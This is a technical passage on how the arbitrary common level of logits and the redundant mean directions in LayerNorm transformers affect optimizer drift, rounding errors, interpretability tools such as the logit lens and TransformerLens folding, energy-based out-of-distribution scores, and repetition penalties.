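Liu and colleagues saw different behavior when they trained a GPT language model with 110 million parameters. About 4,000 of the 130,000 tokens in each step had a loss of exactly zero, but computing the loss at higher precision did not slow the growth of the logits. After 100,000 steps, the mean logit was 183 with a 32-bit loss and 498 with a 64-bit loss. Rounding in the loss therefore cannot be the main source of the drift in this model, and may even have slowed it.

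Liu and colleagues attribute the drift to unequal token frequencies, which make frequent tokens' embeddings and hidden vectors reinforce each other. But under the conservation law, if the input and output embeddings are separate and arithmetic is exact, plain gradient descent keeps the mean output embedding constant however unequal the frequencies are. Unequal frequencies can move it only in combination with something else, such as Adam's second moments or tied embeddings. Removing the mean of the output embeddings stabilized the logits in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

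Chen and colleagues also tried Barron and colleagues' repaired loss in their 28-million-parameter models at a learning rate of 0.1. With the output layer in bfloat16 throughout, all five runs still failed, but later. With 32-bit weights and bfloat16 multiplication, none of the five runs failed within 16 billion tokens, although the logits and their rounding error kept growing. Repairing the slopes was enough to prevent the mixed-precision failures for the length of the run, so rounded logits don't fully explain them.

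### Noise in the key biases

In exact arithmetic, the gradient of the loss with respect to a standard key bias is zero, but rounding adds noise to the computed gradient, and Adam can magnify that noise. The following estimate of this effect is derived, not measured.

Suppose the noise has typical size r and a random sign at each step. Then √v is about r, and Adam multiplies the noise by η/(r + ε). Over n steps the bias makes a random walk with a typical distance of

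η√n · r/(r + ε).

Barron and colleagues use the same factor, |g|/(|g| + ε), to describe how Adam treats very small slopes. For η = 0.0003, n = 100,000 and ε = 10⁻⁸, the formula gives:

| Typical noise r | Factor r/(r + ε) | Typical distance after 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.99 | 0.094 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.5 | 0.047 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.01 | 0.0009 |

Adam scales noise larger than ε to about the same step whatever its size, and suppresses noise smaller than ε. If the noise always had the same sign, the distance would grow in proportion to n and could reach 30 in the same run. Decoupled weight decay of 0.1 would limit the distance to 10, but many recipes exempt biases from it.

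Ben-Zaken and colleagues saw no change in BERT's key biases during fine-tuning. This is compatible with the estimate because fine-tuning is short. Even with noise far above ε, 10,000 steps with random signs at a learning rate of 0.0001 would move a bias by only about 0.01.

The noise can easily exceed ε in bfloat16. In *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied FlashAttention-3, a fast attention program that rounds the slopes of the attention scores to bfloat16. The exact slopes for one query sum to zero, but the rounded ones may not. In their four-key example, the slopes are (1.0029, −1, −0.0029, 0). The first rounds to 1, which leaves a sum of −0.0029. If the rounded slopes for query i sum to ρᵢ, the computed slope in the key bias is Σᵢ ρᵢ(qᵢ + b_Q)/√d instead of zero. Rounding to bfloat16 changes a number by up to 0.4 percent, so a score slope of 10⁻⁵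 can have an error of 4 × 10⁻⁸, which is four times ε.

Chen, Dong and colleagues measured what the same error does to the queries, but did not measure key biases. The error adds ρᵢk̄ᵢ/√d to the gradient of query i, where k̄ᵢ is the mean key weighted by that query's attention. The exact gradient would not change if the same vector were added to every key. They trained a model with 450 million parameters on 50 billion tokens. After 25 billion tokens the gradients began to grow a thousandfold, and the loss ended 0.2 higher than with 32-bit attention.

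Part of that failure came from a separate rounding error in the forward pass. Fixing it stopped the blow-up, but in the two worst layers the error in the query slopes was still typically 219 percent of the size of the slopes themselves. Restoring the zero sum after rounding reduced this to 0.34 percent, and the model then reached the same final loss as with 32-bit attention.

Centring the keys, as SageAttention does, delayed the blow-up by about 3 billion tokens but did not prevent it. In the affected layers, almost every query attended to a single key, so k̄ᵢ was nearly that key, and subtracting the plain average of all keys does not remove it. Choosing a centred representative was therefore not enough in attention, because the slopes no longer summed to zero.

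The formula also suggests, again only by derivation, that a redundant key bias could affect training. Although b_K has no effect on attention in exact arithmetic, a large b_K would add the same vector to every k̄ᵢ and so increase the error in the query slopes.

### Adam on the writing side of LayerNorm

The same argument applies to the matrices that write to the residual stream before a LayerNorm. Adding a multiple of **1** to the stream does not change the output, so the entries of the loss gradient with respect to the stream sum to zero at every position. The gradient entries in each column of a writing matrix therefore also sum to zero, as do those for its bias. Gradient descent thus conserves the sum of the weights in each column and the sum of the bias entries, but Adam generally does not.

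Suppose the gradient for a four-entry bias is (0.5, −0.1, −0.1, −0.3). With a learning rate of 0.1, Adam's first step changes the bias by (−0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), which raises its mean by 0.05. The stream's mean rises by the same amount at every position, and the next LayerNorm subtracts this increase.

This drift is probably weaker than that of the output embeddings. Token frequencies differ by orders of magnitude, which makes Adam's second moments differ across tokens. The coordinates of the residual stream have no comparable source of variation, although the gains γ of a trained LayerNorm can still make the gradients larger in some coordinates than in others.

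A large mean would cause rounding errors if the software stored the stream in bfloat16. Adding 1,000 to every coordinate of the earlier vector (7, 1, 1, −1) gives (1007, 1001, 1001, 999). Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers just below 1,024 are 4 apart, so this is rounded to (1008, 1000, 1000, 1000). After LayerNorm's first two steps, the result is (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) instead of (1.67, −0.33, −0.33, −1).

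### Muon keeps the column sums

Muon is a newer optimizer for weight matrices that, unlike Adam, does not rescale each entry separately. It keeps a running average M of the gradient matrix, as momentum does. This average can be written as M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V have perpendicular columns of length one and Σ is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers, the singular values. Muon then orthogonalizes M, meaning that it replaces every singular value with 1, and uses the result, UVᵀ, as the update.

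If every column of M sums to zero, then **1**ᵀM = 0. Multiplying on the right by V and by the inverse of Σ gives **1**ᵀU = 0, and therefore

**1**ᵀUVᵀ = 0.

Every column of the update sums to zero too. In practice Muon approximates UVᵀ with a few polynomial steps of the form

X → aX + bXXᵀX + c(XXᵀ)²X.

Each term has X as its leftmost factor, so if **1**ᵀX = 0, then **1**ᵀ times each term is also zero. The approximation therefore also preserves the zero sum.

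In the three-token example, the gradient matrix has a single nonzero singular value, so Muon rescales the matrix as a whole and keeps the proportions between tokens. The first column of Muon's update direction is (0.294, −0.334, 0.040), which sums to zero, whereas Adam's normalized slopes were (1, −1, 1), which sum to 1.

This property may matter more for the writing matrices than for the output embeddings. Muon's developers describe it as an optimizer for hidden layers, and Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues did not use it for the output layer, only for the rest of the model. In a LayerNorm transformer without weight decay, Muon would conserve the column sums of the writing matrices in exact arithmetic. Muon does not apply to biases, because they are vectors, so their means can still drift if Adam trains them.

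Rounding could weaken the result for the writing matrices. In GPT-2 they have at least as many columns as rows, so a gradient whose columns sum to zero has at least one fewer nonzero singular value than it has rows. If rounding adds a small component along **1**, it can create an extra nonzero singular value, which exact orthogonalization would set to 1 like the others. Muon could then amplify noise along this flat direction, much as Adam may amplify it in the key biases. An output embedding matrix has far more rows than columns, so rounding does not create an extra singular value, and the risk arises only if some of the existing ones are already close to zero. These conclusions about Muon come from the algebra alone. Subtracting the mean of each column from the update would remove the noise in either case.

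## Reading logits when their common level is arbitrary

The mean logit does not affect the softmax output, so its value depends on how a model was trained. Stollenwerk and colleagues found that it was at or near zero in models trained with μ-centring or μ-loss, and below zero in models trained with z-loss or soft-capping. Without any of these methods, it diverged at high learning rates. A raw logit of 5 can therefore be unusually high in one model and ordinary in another.

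### Splitting a logit into contributions

Researchers use logits to study the intermediate steps of a transformer's computation. The logit lens computes logits at an earlier layer by applying the final normalization and the output embedding matrix to the residual stream there, skipping the remaining layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) credits the method to the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who found in 2020 that GPT-2's intermediate predictions converge fairly steadily to the final one.

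Direct logit attribution splits the final logits among the parts of the model that produced them. The final stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs c₁, c₂, … of all attention heads and MLPs. If σ is the divisor in the final RMSNorm and W is the output matrix with the gain folded in, the logits are

z = W(c₁ + c₂ + …)/σ = Wc₁/σ + Wc₂/σ + …

The divisor σ depends on the whole sum, so this split works only if the analyst holds σ at its value from the actual run. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) does this to measure how much each layer contributes to the logit of the most likely token, and centres all logits first.

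Suppose one head contributes (5, 4, 3) to the logits of three tokens, and the other contributions are equal across the tokens. The head raises the first token's probability from 0.333 to 0.665 and lowers the third's to 0.090, even though it adds a positive number to all three logits. The centred contribution, (1, 0, −1), makes this easier to see. Adding the same vector v to every output embedding gives an equivalent model. If v·c/σ = −100, the head's contribution becomes (−95, −96, −97), which is negative for all three tokens but has the same effect on their probabilities.

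Other components get different shifts, because v adds v·cₖ/σ to component k's contribution to every logit. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads and 12 MLPs, which write to a stream with 768 coordinates. If their 156 outputs on some input are linearly independent after the final mean subtraction, a single v can shift each component's contributions by any chosen amount, the same for every logit. Each component's mean raw contribution across the logits is therefore arbitrary on that input.

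Gradients of raw logits have the same problem. Grad-CAM, a method for image classifiers, uses the gradient of one class's logit to draw a heatmap of the image regions behind a prediction. Adding the same input-dependent term t to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but adds the gradient of t to each logit's gradient. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) altered a classifier in this way and radically changed a heatmap that should have located a soccer ball. Heatmaps computed from the softmax outputs did not change.

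In the logit lens, the common shift is the dot product of v with the normalized stream, so it differs between layers. A token's raw logit can therefore rise from layer to layer while its probability stays the same. Centring each layer's logits removes this effect. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that the logit lens also systematically favours some tokens over others until the very end of the network. Centring can't correct this bias because it subtracts the same number from every logit.

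### Four readings compared

The table compares four quantities an analyst might report for token i. Here z̄ is the mean logit over the vocabulary, and the third column assumes a fixed σ.

| Reading | Survives a common shift | Adds up over components | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logit zᵢ | No | Yes | Whether the token gains on the others |
| Centred logit zᵢ − z̄ | Yes | Yes | Which other tokens gain or lose |
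| Logit difference zᵢ − zⱼ | Yes | Yes | All tokens except i and j |
| Log-probability zᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) | Yes | No | How much each component contributed |

The effects of components on log-probabilities don't add, because the log-sum-exp term is not linear. Suppose two components each add (2, 0, 0) to logits that start at zero. The first raises the log-probability of token 1 from −1.099 to −0.240, a gain of 0.859, and the second raises it to −0.036, a gain of only 0.204. Both make the same change to the logits, but the one added first gets about four times the credit. Their centred contributions to the logit of token 1 are both 1.333.

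However, a token's probability can change even when the centred contribution to its logit is zero. The head that contributed (1, 0, −1) after centring lowered the second token's probability from 0.333 to 0.245. A logit difference can mislead even more. Contributions of (1, 0, 50) and (5, 4, 3) both raise token 1's logit by 1 relative to token 2's, but the first gives nearly all the probability to token 3.

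Centring also removes any effect that is the same for all tokens. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) studies how later parts of a model compensate when researchers disable an earlier one. It centres the logits at each position and notes that it therefore can't measure compensation that adds a constant to every logit. With an ordinary softmax this doesn't matter, because such compensation wouldn't change any prediction.

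A component can still affect the probabilities when its contribution to the logits is nearly the same for every token. Its output lengthens the residual stream, which increases σ and shrinks all the differences between logits. If σ doubles, the probabilities (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) become (0.506, 0.307, 0.186). Direct logit attribution holds σ at its final value, so this effect appears only as smaller contributions from all the other components.

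### Centring the output matrix

One can subtract the mean output embedding from every row of the output embedding matrix once, instead of centring the logits for each input. According to the documentation of *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, TransformerLens does this by default when it loads a model, to make components that "just add something to every logit" less misleading. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) includes a short proof that this step leaves the token probabilities unchanged.

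The raw logits change by an amount that varies with the input. Two researchers who load the same GPT-2 weights, one with this processing and one without, will get different logits but the same probabilities for the same sentence. If the output layer has biases, centring only the matrix leaves the mean bias in every logit, but that mean is the same for all inputs.

Centring must be turned off for models that soft-cap their logits because, as shown earlier, a shift before the cap changes the probabilities. TransformerLens therefore disables the step when it loads these models and prints a warning. An analyst can still centre the logits after the cap, since the softmax is applied directly to them. But the cap is nonlinear, so the capped logits are no longer a sum of contributions from the model's components.

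### Which tokens count towards the mean

The vocabulary mean weights all tokens equally, from the most common word to tokens that never appear in text. Suppose the head that contributes (5, 4, 3) also contributes −8 to a fourth token that never appears. The mean falls from 4 to 1, and the centred contributions become (4, 3, 2, −9). The first three tokens all seem to gain again, although the head's effect on their relative probabilities has not changed.

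Real vocabularies contain some tokens that hardly ever occur in the model's training data. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, confirmed 2,450 under-trained tokens among the 151,646 of Qwen1.5-32B, or 1.6 percent. If a component lowered only their logits, by 10 each, the centred contribution to every other token would rise by 0.16. Some unembedding matrices also have rows that correspond to no token in the tokenizer. Land and Bartolo list 50,400 tokens for GPT-J, but its tokenizer, GPT-2's, has only 50,257, so the mean logit depends on whether one includes the extra 143 rows.

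Nothing in the softmax singles out the plain mean. For any weights wⱼ that sum to one, the reading

zᵢ − Σⱼ wⱼzⱼ

survives a common shift, because the shift appears once in each term and cancels. With fixed weights it also adds up over components. The following table applies three choices to the contribution (5, 4, 3), assuming that the model's final probabilities are (0.665, 0.245, 0.090).

| Reference point | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
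|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens equally | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Token 3 only | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Tokens weighted by their final probability | 0.425 | −0.575 | −1.575 |

Using a single token as the reference gives logit differences. Weighting tokens by their probability has a more direct interpretation, because each entry is then the rate at which the token's log-probability changes as the component's contribution grows. This weighting gives almost no weight to tokens with very low probability, and it correctly shows that this head lowers the probability of token 2. However, the reference changes with every input, so no single change to the output matrix can subtract it for all inputs. Weighting tokens by their frequency in text would give a fixed reference, but common words would dominate it.

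### Lengths and angles of output embeddings

Subtracting a mean with fixed weights from the logits is the same as moving the origin of the output embeddings. Researchers often compare embeddings by length or cosine similarity, both of which depend on the origin. The example uses the earlier three-class layer.

| Added to every row | Rows | Length of row 2 | Cosine of rows 1 and 2 | Cosine of rows 1 and 3 |
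|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 1), (1, 0), (2, −1) | 1 | 0 | −0.447 |
| (−1, 0), which centres them | (−1, 1), (0, 0), (1, −1) | 0 | undefined | −1 |
| (10, 10) | (10, 11), (11, 10), (12, 9) | 14.9 | 0.995 | 0.982 |

All three matrices give the same probabilities. In two or more dimensions, we can give any two distinct embeddings almost any cosine by choosing the origin. The cosine is −1 if the origin lies midway between them and close to 1 if the origin is far away. This dependence on the origin may explain part of the gain in word similarity with Coupled Adam, which kept the mean embedding near zero. Subtracting the mean from the ordinary Adam embeddings before computing the cosines might have produced some of the same gain.

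Differences between embeddings do not depend on the origin, but an invertible matrix can still stretch and rotate them if the hidden states change to compensate. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) concludes that training determines the output embeddings at best up to an invertible matrix A and a shift β. There is then no special reason to prefer the usual dot product, because multiplying the embeddings by A can change the angles between them.

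Their solution is to choose a dot product that suits the meaning of words. They call two concepts causally separable if either can change without the other, such as a word's language and whether it refers to a man or a woman (as in king, queen, *roi* and *reine*), and they require the directions of such concepts to be orthogonal. Under the further assumption that the two concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, they derive the dot product

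⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀC⁻¹b,

where C is the covariance matrix of the output embeddings. Neither part of this formula depends on the origin: a and b are differences such as the embedding of "queen" minus that of "king", and a covariance ignores the mean. The choice is still not unique. Their conditions leave d numbers free, and they set all of them to 1 for lack of a principle that would pick other values.

Many concepts, such as "is an animal", have no natural opposite to subtract, so an analyst needs a vector for the concept itself, which requires an origin. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) derives one from an ideal case. Suppose moving the hidden state along some direction makes animal words more likely without changing the relative probabilities among animal words or among the other words. Then all animal words must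 have the same dot product with that direction, and all other words must share another value. Placing the origin so that the other words' value is zero fixes one coordinate, and d such concepts in independent directions determine the origin completely.

This origin is unique only under the convention that words without an attribute score zero. Assigning zero to the animal words instead would give the same probabilities. In practice, Park and colleagues use the vocabulary mean as the origin, since most words lack any given attribute. If a fraction f of the tokens has the attribute and each of them scores b, the mean is fb instead of zero. That is a negligible 0.0002b for a concept with 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary of 256,000, but b/2 for an attribute that half the tokens share.

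They estimated vectors for 593 noun concepts in Gemma-2B from some of the words in each category, then projected other words onto them. On a scale where theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words, held-out members scored near 1 and random words near 0. This pattern disappeared when they shuffled the embeddings among the words, so centring alone doesn't produce it. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the same transformation.

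The angles are weaker evidence. The 2024 paper also reports that vectors for broader and narrower concepts are orthogonal, as its theory predicts, but a critique, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, finds this orthogonality practically everywhere, including where the theory gives no reason to expect it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) similarly separates claims that need a dot product from those that don't. Principal component analysis needs one because it ranks directions by variance, but computing the difference between two group means does not.

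### A search that works with either origin

A measure that depends on the origin can still work well in practice. Land and Bartolo use the cosine distance between output embeddings to find under-trained tokens. Training pushes the embeddings of incorrect tokens away from the hidden vectors, so the embeddings of tokens that are never correct end up pointing in similar directions. Land and Bartolo average the embeddings of some tokens known to be untrained and rank all others by their cosine distance to this average. They then prompt the model to repeat each token in the top 2 percent, and confirm a token as under-trained if its probability stays below 1 percent.

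Land and Bartolo noticed that all the embeddings in the Gemma models were very similar. Since a component common to all output embeddings does not affect predictions, they tried removing it, either by subtracting the mean or by deleting the first principal component. They also tried ordinary distance, which does not depend on the origin. The table shows how many tokens they confirmed with each measure.

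| Model | Cosine | Cosine, centred | Cosine, first component removed | Ordinary distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 3,161 | 3,310 | 2,889 | 3,052 |
| Gemma 7B | 800 | 802 | 797 | 800 |
| Command R | 306 | 302 | 301 | 309 |
| Command R+ | 75 | 79 | 74 | 83 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 49 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 63 | 54 | 63 | 60 |
| OLMo 7B v1.7 | 177 | 178 | 177 | 179 |

No measure is consistently better, probably because the untrained embeddings lie very close together. Two nearly identical vectors have a cosine close to 1 when measured from any origin that isn't close to them. The origin matters much more for pairs of ordinary words, whose embeddings are further apart.

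### Energy scores for unfamiliar inputs

Some methods deliberately use the raw level of the logits. A classifier trained on animals and vehicles will assign one of its classes to a photograph of a house number, often with high confidence. Out-of-distribution detection tries to flag such inputs with a score that is high for familiar inputs and low for unfamiliar ones. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes how the field moved from using the largest softmax probability as this score to using the largest logit and energy scores.

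Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy E = −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) and use −E as the score. They give the example of two images with top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99. The first comes from CIFAR-10, on which they trained the classifier, and has a score of 11.19. The second shows a house number and scores only 7.11. They compared the energy score with the top probability on six sets of unfamiliar images:

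| Unfamiliar images | False positives, top probability | False positives, energy | AUROC, top probability | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iSUN | 56.03% | 33.68% | 89.83 | 92.62 |
| Places365 | 59.48% | 40.14% | 88.20 | 89.89 |
| Texture | 59.28% | 52.79% | 88.50 | 85.22 |
| SVHN | 48.49% | 35.59% | 91.89 | 90.96 |
| LSUN-Crop | 30.80% | 8.26% | 95.65 | 98.35 |
| LSUN-Resize | 52.15% | 27.58% | 91.37 | 94.24 |
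| Average | 51.04% | 33.01% | 90.90 | 91.88 |

False positives are unfamiliar images that pass a threshold set to accept 95 percent of familiar ones. AUROC is the chance, in percent, that a random familiar image scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. Energy reduces false positives on all six sets, but it raises AUROC by only one point on average and lowers it on two of the sets.

But classifiers that make identical predictions can have very different energies. Adding a vector v to every row of the last layer leaves the predictions unchanged but adds v·h to the score. If the hidden vectors h of the two example images are linearly independent, some v adds −6 to the first score and nothing to the second. The scores are then 5.19 and 7.11, which rank the house number as more familiar than the CIFAR-10 image.

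This also undermines the theoretical case for the method, which is Liu and colleagues' argument that energy is aligned with the probability density of the inputs, so that high energy means a rare input. *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector* (2024) proves that energy and density need not be aligned. Even if exp(zᵢ) is exactly the joint density of input x and class i, adding log φ(x) to every logit leaves the class probabilities unchanged for any positive function φ. The score then changes from log p(x) to log p(x) + log φ(x), which can rank the inputs in any order.

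To find out what the score adds to the probabilities, average log pᵢ = zᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) over the n classes and rearrange:

−E = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) = z̄ − (1/n) Σᵢ log pᵢ.

The last term depends only on the probabilities, so the mean logit z̄ is the only other information in the energy score. If the logits are centred, z̄ = 0 and the score is minus the mean log-probability. For example, the logits (1, 0, −1) have log-probabilities of −0.408, −1.408 and −2.408. Their mean is −1.408, and log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) is 1.408. The largest centred logit also depends only on the probabilities, since it equals the largest log-probability minus the mean log-probability. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) uses the same subtraction to recover centred logits from commercial language models whose interfaces provide only log-probabilities, but this method can't recover the raw logits.

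With centred logits, the energy score therefore adds nothing beyond the probabilities, but it can still work better than the top probability because it uses all of them. The top probability saturates, so confident predictions get nearly equal values, such as 1.0 and 0.99, while the mean log-probability keeps growing in magnitude as the other classes' probabilities fall. If the logits of both example images have mean zero, the gap between their energy scores, 11.19 and 7.11, comes entirely from how low those other probabilities are.

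Image classifiers probably come close to this case. *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector* trained its cross-entropy models, including those for the energy score, by gradient descent with a momentum of 0.9 and a weight decay of 0.0001. Coupled weight decay shrinks the mean row of the last layer at the rate derived earlier. With a learning rate of 0.1, for instance, less than 1 percent of that row would be left after 50,000 steps. The output biases may keep a nonzero mean, but this adds the same constant to every input's score and doesn't affect the ranking. The success of energy scores is therefore compatible with a mean logit that carries no information. Centring the logits and recomputing the scores would test this directly.

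The best score also varies between architectures. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) found that the top probability worked best for ResNet-50d, energy for MobileNetV3 and the largest logit for Swin Transformer. Differences in the mean logit could contribute, but the three scores also weight the probabilities differently, and the comparison can't separate the two causes.

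*TriScore* (2026) centres each class's logit separately before computing the energy. It subtracts the class's average logit on familiar data, to remove the lasting advantage that some classes have. This cancels a constant added to every logit, but if v·h is added instead, v·(h − h̄) remains, where h̄ is the average hidden vector on the familiar data, so the score still differs between equivalent classifiers.

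Training can make the common level of the logits informative. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned their classifier with a penalty on familiar images whose energy is above a margin m_in and on unfamiliar images whose energy is below a margin m_out. This penalty breaks the translation symmetry of the loss. It reduced the average false positive rate to 3.32 percent, compared with 8.53 percent for a softmax-based fine-tuning method. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that at the optimum the class probabilities are those of an ordinary classifier, while −E rises linearly from −m_out to −m_in with the probability that the input is familiar. The n logits then encode n − 1 numbers about the class and one about familiarity.

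### Repetition penalties

Text generators often apply a repetition penalty to discourage tokens that have already appeared. A common version divides the logit of each such token by a factor r, such as 1.2, if the logit is positive, and multiplies it by r if the logit is negative. The rule needs two cases because dividing a negative logit by r would make the token more likely. The penalty therefore depends on whether a logit is above or below zero, although zero has no special role in the softmax.

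The strength of the penalty depends on the common level. In this calculation, the logits are (2, 1, 0) plus a common shift, r is 1.2 and only token 1 has appeared before. Without a penalty, token 1's probability is 0.665 in every row.

| Common shift | Logit of token 1 | After the penalty | Probability of token 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | −98 | −117.6 | 0.000000006 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0.665 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.833 | 0.627 |
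| 0 | 2 | 1.667 | 0.587 |
| 100 | 102 | 85 | 0.00000008 |

At a shift of −2 the penalty has no effect, and at ±100 it effectively bans the token. A value of r that works well for one model can therefore fail for another with the same probabilities. The shift v·h changes with the context, so the penalty's strength can also vary between positions in a text.

A model trained with z-loss may have a subtler version of the problem. Z-loss encourages each logit to be close to the logarithm of its token's probability. If it is, a token with probability 0.9 has a logit of −0.105, and the penalty lowers it only to −0.126. The penalty is then weakest for the tokens the model is most likely to repeat. Subtracting a fixed number from the logits of repeated tokens avoids the dependence on the common level, because it lowers them relative to the other tokens' logits by the same amount in every equivalent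 model.

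## Reading weights and activations after removing the redundant parts

The free shifts of a LayerNorm transformer affect its weights and internal activations as well as its logits. Analysts can remove most of this freedom by folding and centring the parameters before examining the model. The processed model gives the same probabilities as the original, but many of its weights and activations differ, so a tool fitted to one version may fail on the other.

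### Four steps that keep the probabilities

Apart from centring the output matrix, the processing in TransformerLens amounts to four steps:

1. Fold the γ and β of each LayerNorm into the layers that read its output.
2. Subtract the mean from each row of the folded reading weights.
3. Centre everything that writes to the residual stream, including the embeddings.
4. Fold the value biases into the attention output bias.

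In the earlier LayerNorm example, the gains were (3, 3, 6, 1), the biases were (1, 0, 0, 2), and a reading row (1, 2, 0, 1) turned the layer's output into 5. The first two steps change that row as follows:

| Version | Row of weights | Length of row | Bias | Vector the row reads | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 2, 0, 1) | 2.45 | 0 | (6, −1, −2, 1) | 5 |
| γ and β folded | (3, 6, 0, 1) | 6.78 | 3 | (1.67, −0.33, −0.33, −1) | 5 |
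| Row centred | (0.5, 3.5, −2.5, −1.5) | 4.58 | 3 | (1.67, −0.33, −0.33, −1) | 5 |

The third weight is 0 in the first two versions and −2.5 in the last. A zero weight therefore doesn't mean that the row's output is independent of the third coordinate. The coordinates of the normalized vector always sum to zero, so none of them can change alone.

The order of the first two steps matters. Centring the original row before folding in γ gives (0, 1, −1, 0), which changes the output from 5 to 1. For the second input in the earlier example, the same mistake changes the output from 11 to 9. The errors are 4 and 2, so no single bias can correct both.

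Each step changes different quantities:

| Step | Activations that change | Weight gradients that change |
|---|---|---|
| Fold γ and β | The LayerNorm's output | Those of the reading weights |
| Centre the reading weights | None | None |
| Centre the writing weights | The residual stream and every contribution to it lose their means | None |
| Fold the value biases | The values and each head's output lose a constant | Those of the attention output matrix |

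Steps 2 and 3 don't change any gradients, because they move the parameters along fixed flat directions. Folding γ and β changes them, because it changes the vector that each row reads. A row's gradient is that vector times the derivative of the loss with respect to the row's output. If the derivative is 1, the gradient in the example changes from (6, −1, −2, 1) to (1.67, −0.33, −0.33, −1), and its last entry changes sign.

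None of the four steps changes the raw logits in exact arithmetic. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* advises against processing when the logits have to match those of the original model, and attributes the mismatch to folding. Apart from rounding, the mismatch comes from centring the output matrix instead. The same page recommends processing for direct logit attribution, saying that raw weights give wrong attributions. This happens if the analyst multiplies a component's output directly by the output matrix, but raw weights also give the right answer if the analyst includes γ and subtracts the mean by hand.

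Apollo Research pointed out in a 2024 post that the γ and β of GPT-2's final LayerNorm can't be folded into the existing output weights, because the model shares its output matrix with the token embeddings and has no output bias. Folding them requires a separate copy of the output matrix, with 50,257 × 768 ≈ 38.6 million entries, and a new bias for each token. The separate copy can also be centred without adjusting the position embeddings.

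For models with RMSNorm, the TransformerLens guidance is to fold only the gain and to switch off bias folding and weight centring. RMSNorm does not subtract a mean, so centring would change what the model computes.

Rounding can also make a processed model differ slightly from the original. This matters most in mixture-of-experts models, where a tiny error can change which expert the router selects. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports logit errors with a standard deviation of about 0.002 in tests on Mixtral in 16-bit precision, and suggests skipping the processing to reduce them.

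### The division by the standard deviation

After these steps, each LayerNorm only divides by the standard deviation σ, and this division can't be folded into the weights. Direct logit attribution works around this by holding σ fixed, but the result can differ from the effect of deleting a component.

For example, one head might contribute (2, 0, −2, 0) to the centred stream (5, −1, −1, −3), which has σ = 3. For a token whose output row is (1, 0, 0, 0), attribution with a fixed σ gives the head a contribution of 2/3 ≈ 0.667 to the logit. Deleting the head's output leaves (3, −1, 1, −3), with σ ≈ 2.236, so the logit falls from 1.667 to 1.342, a change of only 0.325.

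Baroni and colleagues measured this discrepancy for every attention head of the smallest GPT-2 on 1,000 text sequences. The average error was 49 percent of the average effect, compared with 58 percent in a copy fine-tuned with LayerNorm in place and zero in their copy without the division by σ. The last error is zero because effects add up exactly under a linear map. The other two figures depend on the choice of origin for the output embeddings, because they are based on the logit of one token rather than a difference between tokens.

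Removing LayerNorm's division did not make attribution patching more accurate. This method uses a gradient to estimate the effect of swapping one activation for another, which takes less compute than making the swap. On 480 prompts, its errors were about as large without LayerNorm as with it. Baroni and colleagues conclude that the errors probably come from the model's other nonlinear parts.

The model without the division also lacks one of the original's mechanisms. Some neurons in the last MLP of GPT-2 Medium change all logits almost equally and affect the predictions through σ. Replacing the activations of three such neurons with their averages raised the loss of the original model but had no effect without the division. The model without the division was also more confident, with an average entropy of 2.53 instead of 2.86. This model is easier to analyse, but findings about it still have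 to be checked in the original.

### Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe predicts some property of the input from a weighted sum of activations. The probe (1, 1, 0, 0) gives 8 for the stream (7, 1, 1, −1). After centring, the stream is (5, −1, −1, −3) and the same probe gives 4. In general, centring lowers the result by the stream's mean times the sum of the probe's weights. If the mean varies between inputs, changing the probe's threshold can't fully correct for this shift.

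A probe fitted to the raw residual stream can use the mean of each activation vector's entries, which every later LayerNorm removes. It could therefore predict a property accurately from a number that has no effect on the model's output. Subtracting the mean from each vector before fitting the probe prevents this.

A sparse autoencoder splits an activation vector into many features, most of them inactive on any given input. It computes each feature's activation by taking a weighted sum, as a probe does, and applying a ReLU or a threshold, so centring the stream can switch features on or off. An autoencoder trained on the raw stream also learns to reconstruct the mean, although the mean doesn't affect the model's output.

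An autoencoder trained on centred activations can be used with the raw model if the mean is first subtracted from each vector. Using one trained on raw activations with the processed model is harder, because that model no longer contains the means.

Steering vectors, which researchers add to the stream to change a model's behaviour, transfer better. The vectors (3, 1, 1, −1) and (2, 0, 0, −2) differ only in their mean, so they have the same effect in both models. But their lengths are 3.46 and 2.83, so if a researcher rescales both to the same length, the part that affects the model is about 22 percent larger in the centred one. Folding also removes γ from the LayerNorm's output, so researchers must divide each coordinate of a steering vector for that output by the corresponding gain.

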